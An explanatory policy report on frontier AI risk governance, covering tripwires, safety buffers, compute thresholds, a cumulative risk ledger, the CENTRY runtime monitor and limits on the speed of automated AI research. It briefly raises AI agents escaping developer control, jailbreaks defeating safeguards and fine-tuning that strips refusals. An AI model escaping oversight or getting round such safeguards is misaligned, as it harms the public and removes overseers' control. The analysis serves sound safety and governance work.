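Google DeepMind began with a similar schedule. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. To cover the time between rounds of testing, it designed early-warning tests, each with an alert level set below the Critical Capability Level it was meant to warn of.

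Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these alerts in 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached its first threshold for help with cyberattacks, but that a revised model might do so within the next few months. It responded by testing for cyber capabilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, but did not withdraw the model.

The alert is a second tripwire with a milder response. A false alarm at the real threshold can delay a product, which gives managers a reason to dispute the result. At the alert level, a false alarm leads only to some extra testing and early safeguards, so the developer can set that level low. The alert also lets engineers start work on safeguards that take a long time to build, well before the release decision.

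A model that has passed the alert could be one month from the threshold or twelve, and its successors will probably pass the alert too. Unless the developer adds a second alert or a harder test, it gets no further warning until a model reaches the threshold. A promise to "accelerate the safeguards" is also weak without a date. A stronger version would commit the developer to having the safeguards working within, say, four months of an alert, and to not releasing a model that is more capable in that area until they were.

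### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a safety buffer and a forecast. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. In the opening principles of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one shows that the risk can be "conclusively ruled out", which puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to do less.

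When a signatory decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to suit the particular risk and allow for growth in the model's capabilities after the assessment, for errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and for safeguards that fail or that attackers get around.

The buffer in the 40-hour example covers only growth and test error. The allowance for failing safeguards needs a different calculation because it applies to the key control indicator. The hypothetical developer might, for example, require its safeguards to let through at most a tenth of attempted misuse. If its testers might be missing half of the working jailbreaks, the measured rate must be no higher than a twentieth.

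The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and developers can be just as vague in their own policies. An August 2025 framework on METR's website (METR, 2025) provides for safety margins "based on uncertainty levels", which could mean 5 percent or 500 percent. Outsiders can check a margin only if the developer publishes the figure and the reasoning behind it.

Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. For a measure that grows by doubling, the calculation is

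time to the next tier = headroom in doublings × doubling time

Sol's headroom below a 40-hour tier, for example, could have been anywhere from zero to three doublings by METR's standard method. If the doubling time could be anywhere between 89 days and seven months, the forecast for reaching the tier ranges from now to 21 months from now. That range is too wide for planning a product launch, but it still shows that a developer whose safeguards take a year to build should already have started building them.

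### Computation as the limit itself

A buffer helps only someone who is already testing a model. Legislators also needed a rule for which models developers must test, and they chose the amount of computation used in training, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate for language models is that each token of training text takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations.

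Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this limit covered every frontier model when the code of practice came out in July 2025, but the figure might change. The European Commission can amend the limit, and can also place a model below it in the same category.

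American rules use a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's 10²⁵ operations. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties but fall outside California's law.

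Many companies build on models that others have trained, so the rules also have to cover modifications. California adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to that of the original training. A company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would cross the limit. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵.

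A threshold of one third of the original model's training compute is a sensible test of whether somebody has in effect built a new model, but a poor measure of danger. In its first policy, Anthropic thought it almost certain that fine-tuning for less than 1 percent of a model's training cost could remove its refusals. Doing this to a model with public weights would make it far more dangerous while using less than a thirtieth of the compute that triggers the duties.

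### How a fixed compute limit erodes

If better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability at a steady rate, the time until the ability needs only a tenth as much is

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly gain in efficiency)

The table follows an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it takes 10²⁵ | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
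| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 8.4-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 × 10²³ |

The last row multiplies the two gains in Anthropic's footnote, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. The second was an informal guess, so the row shows how bad the erosion could be and is not a forecast. But even at the slowest rate, a model with the same ability could fall below the American limit almost at once and below the European one in a little over two years.

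Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year up to 2024. If that rate continues, the largest training run will be about 74 times larger after three years, and a fixed compute limit will cover many models that are unremarkable for their time.

Whether legislators should raise or lower the limit depends on what they want it to catch. If they want to catch a particular known danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, they would have to lower it every year as building a model that can provide that help took less compute. They would have to raise it as the frontier moved to catch models that may have abilities nobody has seen before. Since one limit can't serve both purposes for long, legislators have to decide which matters more before the yearly review of definitions that California requires from 2027 can settle whether to raise or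 lower it.

A limit on effective compute would adjust automatically for better methods. At a threefold yearly gain, a training run of 10²⁵ operations three years from now would count as 2.7 × 10²⁶ by today's standard and would exceed the American limit. But nobody can measure effective compute directly. Somebody has to choose the reference models and tests, and Anthropic described how to measure it as an open research question. A legal limit on effective compute would bring back many of the disputes that lawmakers avoided by counting operations.

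Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses while answering, which made the difference between failure and success on The Last Ones. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters would use 2 × 10¹⁹ operations in an attempt of 100 million tokens. That is two millionths of the EU's limit, and none of it would count towards the limit because the attack is not training.

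Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates another gap in compute limits. A student model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations for its own training, even if its teacher took 10²⁶. The student won't match the teacher at everything, but it may come close in the area its developer cares about. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, but cheaper students would still fall outside it.

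### Why keep a compute limit at all

The best argument for counting operations is that a developer knows the total before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model to test. The developer has to decide how many chips to reserve and for how long, and can use those numbers to calculate the total to within a small factor. A developer in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the limit, which can be long before the model is finished.

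Training compute is also hard to misreport by accident. A tester who allows too few tokens will underrate a model's hacking ability, but that mistake doesn't change the number of operations used to train it. Outsiders can check the developer's figure against its chips, electricity use or cloud bills. Two inspectors with the same records should reach nearly the same total, but no one can claim they would agree as closely on what counts as "significantly help" or "severe scale".

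Computation is still not a good guide to what a developer should do about a model. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in their knowledge of virology or their skill at breaking into networks, depending on the training data. A compute limit doesn't show which safeguards a model needs, and a developer that treated it as a ceiling would give up useful models along with dangerous ones. Capability limits avoid these problems because they are based on the danger itself. They also remain useful as methods improve, since help with a biological weapon is as harmful from a small model as from a large one.

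It is sensible to use computation as a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, and to base later decisions on capabilities. European rules already work roughly this way. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations brings a developer under the Act's systemic-risk duties, and the code's risk tiers govern its decisions after that. Under this approach, setting the limit too low is a smaller mistake than setting it too high. A company that trains a harmless model just above the limit pays for some unnecessary tests, though tests for hacking needn't cost much. The paperwork and expert staff would cost a small company much more, so a lower limit should come with lighter duties for models that show little capability in a first set of tests.

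Models below the limit remain the weak point, and their number will steadily increase as the limit erodes. The Act doesn't require developers to test these models for systemic risk unless the Commission designates them. The Commission can designate a small model with dangerous abilities, but only after somebody has discovered those abilities.

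## Keeping account across successive releases

Tripwires, safety buffers and compute limits all apply to one model at a time. Suppose a developer refuses to release any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and over several years it releases twenty models that only just pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

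although no release broke the rule. To keep the chance for all twenty at 1 percent, the developer would have to hold each model to about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

The 18 percent figure assumes that the models fail independently. If all twenty shared a flaw that would make them fail together or not at all, the chance could be as low as 1 percent. If no two models could fail together, it would be 20 percent, the sum of the individual risks. The chance can't exceed that sum, however the risks are related. So a developer that adds up its risks will not understate the total, provided that each estimate is right and takes account of the other models on the market.

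### A ledger for five releases

A hypothetical developer accepts a 1 percent chance per year that its models cause a catastrophe. If one point is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the developer has a budget of 100 points. Each entry in its ledger is the risk that a model would add over a full year on the market.

| Date | What the developer does or learns | Change | Running total | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
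| 1 January | Releases model A as an online service | +30 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 March | Releases model B as an online service | +35 | 65 | 35 |
| 1 May | Adds stronger safeguards to B | −15 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 June | Publishes the weights of model C | +20 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 September | Withdraws A | −30 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 October | Releases model D as an online service | +45 | 85 | 15 |
| 1 November | Learns that users have made C more capable | +10 | 95 | 5 |
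| 1 December | Wants to release model E as an online service | +25 | 120 | −20 |

The developer has only 5 points left, too few to release E, even though E carries less risk than A, B or D did at release and would look acceptable if judged alone. To release E, the developer must withdraw B or improve the safeguards on D or E enough to cut risk by 20 points. Deleting C from its website would free no points, because other people hold copies.

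The developer needs as much evidence to take points off the ledger as to add them. The 15 points it took off on 1 May go back on as soon as somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats B's new safeguards. Withdrawing A frees 30 points only if nobody has stolen its weights.

Published weights are the hardest entry to manage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such a release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. The developer also can't see how people use the model, and any fix reaches only those who choose to install it. The paper concludes that a developer should set its tripwires lower for a model whose weights it will publish. It could do this by entering C in the ledger at 30 points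 rather than 20 from the start, to account for outsiders' likely improvements.

The charge for C could also fall. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for software flaws. They add that the largest models need so much computing power that the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups, but this limit will weaken as computing gets cheaper. Until defences improve, C's 30 points carry over each year. Four models like it would exceed the budget even if the developer withdrew everything else.

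The ledger limits the yearly rate of risk at any moment. This is a better rule than limiting the risk actually run during the calendar year, which would give managers a reason to save their riskiest releases for December. Model A, for example, was on sale for eight months, so a calendar count would include only 20 of its 30 points, and the year's total would be about 64 points without E. Releasing E for December would add only 2 more. The developer could therefore release E and report a total of 66, but it would start the next year with models that carry 120 points a year.

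### Where addition goes wrong

Successive models from one developer largely replace each other. Suppose the same group of attackers would cause 20 points of risk with B alone or 45 points with D alone. If both models are available, each attacker uses the better one, so the total is 45 points, not 65. A developer that added the two would overstate its risk by 20 points. It might then withdraw B to make room for E, which would lower its calculated total by 20 points without reducing the actual risk.

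A better method is to estimate the risk from everything on sale, with and without the new model, and record the difference. By this method, D adds 25 points, and withdrawing B afterwards frees no points.

But complete replacement is also an assumption. Some attackers may stay with B because D has stricter identity checks. Others may use D for planning and B for the steps that D refuses, which could make the two models together more dangerous than either alone. Accidents also differ from misuse. If each of two AI agents might escape its developer's control, running both creates two chances of an escape, whichever one is more capable. A reasonable rule would be to add up accident risks in full and discount misuse risks only where there is evidence that attackers have switched models.

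The calculation gets harder when several developers sell models at the same time. If their risks add up, four developers that each keep their risk within 1 percent can together create a risk of nearly 4 percent. If attackers choose the most useful and least protected model, the total will be closer to the risk from that one model, and the other three developers can do little to reduce it. No company can tell from its own records which case applies, because it can't see what an attacker does on a rival's service. Somebody with access to all four companies' records would have to track the industry's total risk.

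### Marginal risk

The baseline in the with-and-without method can also include rivals' models. The difference is then the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that baseline. Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

If the baseline is the most dangerous model on the market, it can rise with every release. Suppose that model carries 20 points of risk, and two developers take turns releasing a model 10 percent more dangerous than the last. The seventeenth release takes the risk past 100 points, although no release adds more than about 9 points. Alaga and Chen raised this "boiling frog" objection in 2025, named after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it is too late to jump out.

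A fixed baseline prevents the drift. OpenAI's biological threshold and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold already have one, and Anthropic added one when it reworded its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under the July 2026 version, a model reaches that threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests judging this against a world where the best available models are those of 2023.

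Developers reply that they are responsible only for the risk their own models add. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding one's own model hurts its honest users and barely slows an attacker. Anthropic goes further, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and that OpenAI also takes other developers' behaviour into account.

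A ledger can't be based on this reply, even though the reply may be right about what one company can achieve alone. Suppose four developers sell equally dangerous models, and attackers would cause 45 points of risk with any one of them. Each developer can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, because attackers would use one of the other three models if it withdrew its own. The four claims add up to zero while the public bears 45 points. An industry ledger could assign each developer a quarter of the total, or 11.25 points. These shares would account for the whole risk, though they wouldn't measure what any one developer's withdrawal would achieve.

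A developer therefore needs to estimate both marginal risk, to judge what its own decision will change, and absolute risk, to judge whether the public is already bearing too much. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must publish its comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board, must both approve. These rules make a marginal argument more visible and harder for managers to use alone, but they don't cap absolute risk.

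### How the US nuclear regulator keeps account

Owners of nuclear power plants often want to change their equipment or procedures, and a series of individually acceptable changes could make a plant unacceptably risky. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses this in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of a guide first published in 1998.

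The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of severe damage to the reactor's core. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for the risk that people nearby will die of cancer. A second measure, for large early releases of radioactive material, stands in for the risk of early death. The guide's limits on a proposed change depend on both how much it would add to core damage frequency and the plant's total core damage frequency.

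| Increase in yearly core damage frequency | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Will normally consider the change, whatever the total |
| From 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Will not normally consider it |

If a plant has a total of 5 in 100,000 and its owner keeps proposing changes that each add 5 in a million, the tenth change would bring the total to 1 in 10,000. The NRC would then not normally consider another change of the same size. Very small changes could continue for longer, so the guide also calls for tracking their cumulative effect and considering it in each decision.

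The owner must also justify the analysis, show that the change preserves several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor its effects afterwards. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let owners drop measures that weren't needed for adequate protection. It allowed only small increases in risk because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry, and both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

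If the invented developer's 100-point budget corresponds to the plant's total of 1 in 10,000, the largest change the regulator would normally consider under these rules is 10 points. All five of the developer's releases, at 20 to 45 points each, would exceed that limit.

AI developers lack several things they would need to copy the system, most importantly an accepted risk model. American engineering societies have a standard for estimating core damage frequency, which the NRC has endorsed. When groups of estimators used the same method for cybercrime, their estimates differed tenfold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the use of established risk-management methods for frontier AI is still limited, that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that some emerging AI safety practices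 may undermine established risk management.

A plant is also easier to keep account of because it changes less. When an owner replaces a pump, most of the reactor and most of the analysis stay the same. A new AI model can differ from the previous one in every ability, and customers then connect it to tools the developer never tested. Finally, the NRC can refuse a change to a plant, whereas an AI developer's own managers usually decide whether to release a model.

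Developers could adopt the two-part limit before there is an accepted risk model. They could require stronger evidence for a release when the total risk from their existing models is already high, even if they could only rank that total as low, medium or high.

### The record on The Last Ones

A ledger depends on estimates of how much the risk grows from one release to the next, and few tests have public results for a series of models under similar conditions. The best public record comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, and by April Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack.

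The 16 steps that remained in February, half the total, took about two months. The average had risen by five steps in the previous ten weeks or so, and at that pace the remaining steps would have taken until late September. A developer looking at these scores in February might therefore have concluded that it had plenty of time.

One possible reason is that small gains in reliability have a large effect on a long chain of steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing at every step and stops at its first failure. The table shows the failure rate that would produce each result.

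| Result | Chance of failing at each step |
|---|---|
| Averages 11 steps | 7.8% |
| Averages 16 steps | 4.7% |
| Completes all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts | 1.6% |

On these assumptions, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 cut the failure rate by about 40 percent. A further cut of two thirds was enough to take a model from completing half the attack on average to finishing it most of the time. The real steps are not equally hard, and a few difficult ones may have held back the earlier models. The calculation therefore shows only how a modest improvement can produce a sudden success.

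The choice of measure therefore matters for a ledger. If a developer recorded risk only for completed attacks, it would enter nothing for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and then a large amount for Mythos Preview. Recording risk in proportion to the steps completed would give earlier warning, but completing 16 steps does not carry half the risk of completing 32 if a thief gets the data only at the end. The best approach is probably to record risk based on the highest completion rate that the tests have not ruled out, and to use the average number of steps completed to forecast the next entry, with a wide margin.

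### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest existing practice to a published ledger. Each report must cover all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, as well as some models in internal use. Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

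These reports are a better basis for tracking risk across releases than system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The company expects to analyse similar models together, which could prevent it from counting the same attackers twice. Each report must also describe important changes in safeguards since the previous one and review decisions made in that period to start using certain models internally.

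However, the policy doesn't require a probability, a unit of harm or a running total. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and doesn't tie the term to a number of deaths or dollars. It can therefore give the required overall assessment entirely in words. If Anthropic rated the overall risk as low in one report and again in the next, after three more releases, a reader couldn't tell whether the risk had doubled. The policy also sets no level of overall risk at which releases must stop. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

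Anthropic could make the reports much more like a ledger without claiming to know the exact chance of catastrophe. For each threat, it could estimate by what factor the risk had changed since the last report and name the releases and safeguards responsible. Analysts who can't tell whether a risk is 1 or 10 in 10,000 may still be able to judge that a new model has raised it by half. If three reports in a row estimated an increase of that size, readers could calculate that the risk had grown about 3.4-fold. Errors in these estimates would build up, so the company would need to re-estimate the whole risk every year or so. But the public could see a steady rise that they would miss in a series of separate verdicts.

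### CENTRY and continuous tracking

Even a quarterly report can miss a change that happens within days, such as a new jailbreak. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose tracking a risk budget continuously while an AI system is in use.

They define risk as expected harm, meaning the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. They then divide the budget for one deployed system among its data, its hardware and its model:

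total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

The monitor has no access to the system's internals and can't measure these risks directly. It predicts the system's next exchange with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. It estimates a hidden risk state for each of the three components from the whole history of exchanges. If a component's risk rating is too high, the monitor restricts or reconfigures that component, for example by cutting off a source of data. It also continually updates its own model.

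In the worked example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. It has nearly always been somewhat cautious when answering questions about combining drugs, so the monitor assigns a probability of only 4 percent to a confident answer without a source. When the assistant gives such an answer, the monitor calculates its "surprise" as −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the alarm level of 2.5. It also estimates a 97.7 percent probability that the hidden risk state for data is above zero, which exceeds the 30 percent limit, while the ratings for hardware and the model stay low. The monitor therefore disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence. It predicts that the data rating will then fall to about 2 percent.

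Banerjee and Raju make clear that all these numbers are invented. The 97.7 percent is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not an amount of risk, so a developer couldn't enter it in a ledger measured in deaths, dollars or chances of catastrophe. The developer would first need evidence of how the rating relates to real harm.

The central mathematical result gives conditions under which all three components probably stay within their budgets. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5 percent chance of any breach over 100 time steps. Three components over 100 steps give 300 possible breaches, so dividing the 5 percent equally allows each a chance of 1 in 6,000. If the monitor keeps every estimated chance below that figure, with enough room for its own error, the total chance of a breach can't exceed 5 percent. Like the ledger, the proof relies on the fact that the combined chance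 can't be more than the sum of the separate chances.

The mathematics is sound, but the conditions are demanding. The monitor's error has to be smaller than 1 in 6,000, or it would use up the whole allowance. If the monitor checked the system every hour for a year, each allowance would shrink to about 1 in 500,000. Nobody could confirm such accuracy for catastrophes that have rarely or never happened. The result also assumes that a working intervention is always available. That is plausible for an online service whose operator can cut off data or computing power, but not for published weights.

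Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on large AI systems or benchmark data. They propose sensible tests, such as deliberately worsening one component and checking whether only its rating rises. Until someone runs these tests, there is no evidence that the monitor can distinguish data problems from model problems, or that its interventions reduce harm.

The framework also keeps account of a single system over time, but not across a developer's successive releases or between competitors. The alarm is the part developers could use soonest. An unexpected change in a system's behavior could prompt them to retest it and correct its ledger entry before the next report is due. The alarm would miss misuse that looks like normal activity, and Banerjee and Raju warn that an expected exchange can still be risky and a surprising one harmless.

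## Limits on the speed of progress

Limits on hacking or virology guard against particular kinds of damage, but automated AI research, in which models improve later models, leads to no single kind, so a developer has no obvious harm to enter in a risk budget. Anterola and colleagues consider a risk model for automated AI research infeasible for now because it has no precedent. They propose limiting the speed of AI progress instead.

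Faster progress uses up every other safety margin sooner. In the earlier example, a developer had a 40-hour tripwire and a five-month gap before new safeguards were working. With horizons doubling every four months, it had to act at a measured horizon of 16.8 hours. If horizons doubled every two months, it would have to act at about 7 hours, and at five times the original speed, at about half an hour. A buffer that large would restrict almost every useful model, so the developer would need either faster safeguards or slower progress.

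Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, write that less headroom could give people defending against engineered viruses less time to prepare, and could let models improve faster than the systems that monitor them. Companies also seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. If progress sped up, the same delay would leave the public much further behind. Fist and Khan add that automation could reduce human oversight. A speed limit addresses that danger only indirectly, since a company could hand its research over to models without speeding up.

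### Three developers' thresholds

The table compares the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026.

| Framework | Speed-up | Duration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | Double | Two years' progress in one year | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "substantially accelerating" | Not stated | Historical rates |
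| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (Critical) | Five times | "several months" | Progress in 2024 |

The thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern acceleration that comes from AI. Anthropic's also requires that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for much of the doubling in the speed of progress. OpenAI gives the example of a model improvement in four weeks as large as the one between its earlier models o1 and o3. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the speed-up.

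Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort usually brings less than twice the progress. Anthropic illustrates this with a normal year in which computation and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model to meet High, OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

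To compare Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's fivefold one, Anterola and colleagues calculate how much progress each allows beyond the trend:

extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × duration

Anthropic's criterion, progress at twice the trend for a year, amounts to one extra year of progress. So does progress at five times the trend for "several months", if that means three months. The proposal is therefore a minimum rule that all three companies could accept: a developer reaches the threshold when a model speeds AI progress up to at least five times the trend for at least three months.

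Thresholds that correspond to the same amount of extra progress don't necessarily trigger together. A developer that doubled its pace for a year would meet Anthropic's threshold but not come near the common one. Even at four times the trend for a year, it would gain three extra years of progress without triggering the common threshold. A limit on extra progress, such as one extra year within any 12 months, would catch all these cases and be simple to state.

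### The trend-break test

To make the rule measurable, Anterola and colleagues chose to track progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and stays useful as long as some of those tests remain hard. They decided against METR's time horizons because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. The index can miss some abilities and still work, because the rule depends on how fast the score changes.

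They then fit a straight line to one company's scores over a fixed period, such as 2024. The slope is the baseline. When the company produces a new best model, they calculate

speed-up = (points gained ÷ years since the earlier model) ÷ baseline points per year

The threshold is met if the speed-up is at least five and the two models are at least three months apart. A company that releases models more often than every three months has to compare the new one with an older predecessor. This will be common. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

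Epoch AI, which maintains the index, estimates that the best score from any company has risen about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Against that baseline, a developer would have to gain 17.5 to 19 points in three months to trigger the fivefold rule, a gain that takes 15 months at the normal rate. Reaching Anthropic's doubling threshold would require a gain of 28 to 30 points in a year.

Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the index. That version uses different tests from Epoch's, so their scores aren't comparable.

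| Models compared | Points gained | Days between | Points per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Opus 4.6 was too recent to count under the three-month rule, but even the comparison with it falls short of five. Both comparisons are above two, though neither covers a full year.

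### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and its system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That figure is a minimum, so the actual speed-up could have been double or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7 times. On 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR published an estimate of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

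Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. METR also concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year, which is close to the doubling Anthropic itself described. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, based on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

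Anthropic's wording can be read more strictly, because it compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and that rate may have risen too. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.18 times the old pace without AI, and AI would have multiplied that pace by about 1.6. On this reading, if AI's share stayed at 80 percent, the total speed-up would have to reach about 2.7 before AI had doubled the rate of progress.

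The top of METR's interval is above 2.7, so the estimate doesn't rule out a doubling on either reading. Anthropic could settle at least the wording question by stating which baseline it means. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

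### Claude "leads" 26 percent of the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. That six-month rise may seem inconsistent with a pace of progress that hasn't clearly doubled.

A large increase in automated work can bring a much smaller increase in progress, because people still have to decide what to try and experiments still have to wait for computing power. If AI did 26 hours of a 100-hour research project instantly and the other 74 hours stayed the same, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast.

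That calculation also shows that the 26 percent can't explain the whole speed-up. Most of it must come from AI assisting people with work they still lead, as METR found. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Employees estimated their own productivity gain at around 12 times, but METR considered those quick, informal answers very weak evidence. One person's productivity is also a poor guide to the whole company's pace.

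The speed of progress lags behind the share of work Claude leads, partly because much of the research behind a model released in September took place months earlier, when Claude led less of it. The share of work therefore gives better early warning, while the speed of progress is a better measure of what automation has achieved. A developer could use both, with a milder response when the share reaches a preset level and a stronger one when progress accelerates.

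For now, Anthropic is the source of both numbers. It used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and it chose the tests in its version of the index. Outsiders have found problems with its earlier accounts. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR later said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

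Even METR's November report is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a problem for any limit on speed, since the best evidence of what is accelerating research may also help someone accelerate it. But it is a weaker reason to withhold dated test scores, which would let outsiders repeat the basic calculation without learning how Anthropic achieved the gains.

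### Weaknesses of the trend-break test

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that the jump with Mythos was one data point, which doesn't establish a trend, and that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain it. METR's estimate of 1.9 times, which covers more models and uses a different baseline period, is well below the 2.7 times that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview.

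Measurement error makes estimates of pace especially unreliable over short periods. Suppose the baseline is 15 points a year, a developer has doubled its pace, and each score could be off by up to two points. Over three months the developer gains 7.5 points, but the measured gain could be anywhere from 3.5 to 11.5, or 0.9 to 3.1 times the baseline pace. Over a year, the range narrows to between 1.7 and 2.3 times.

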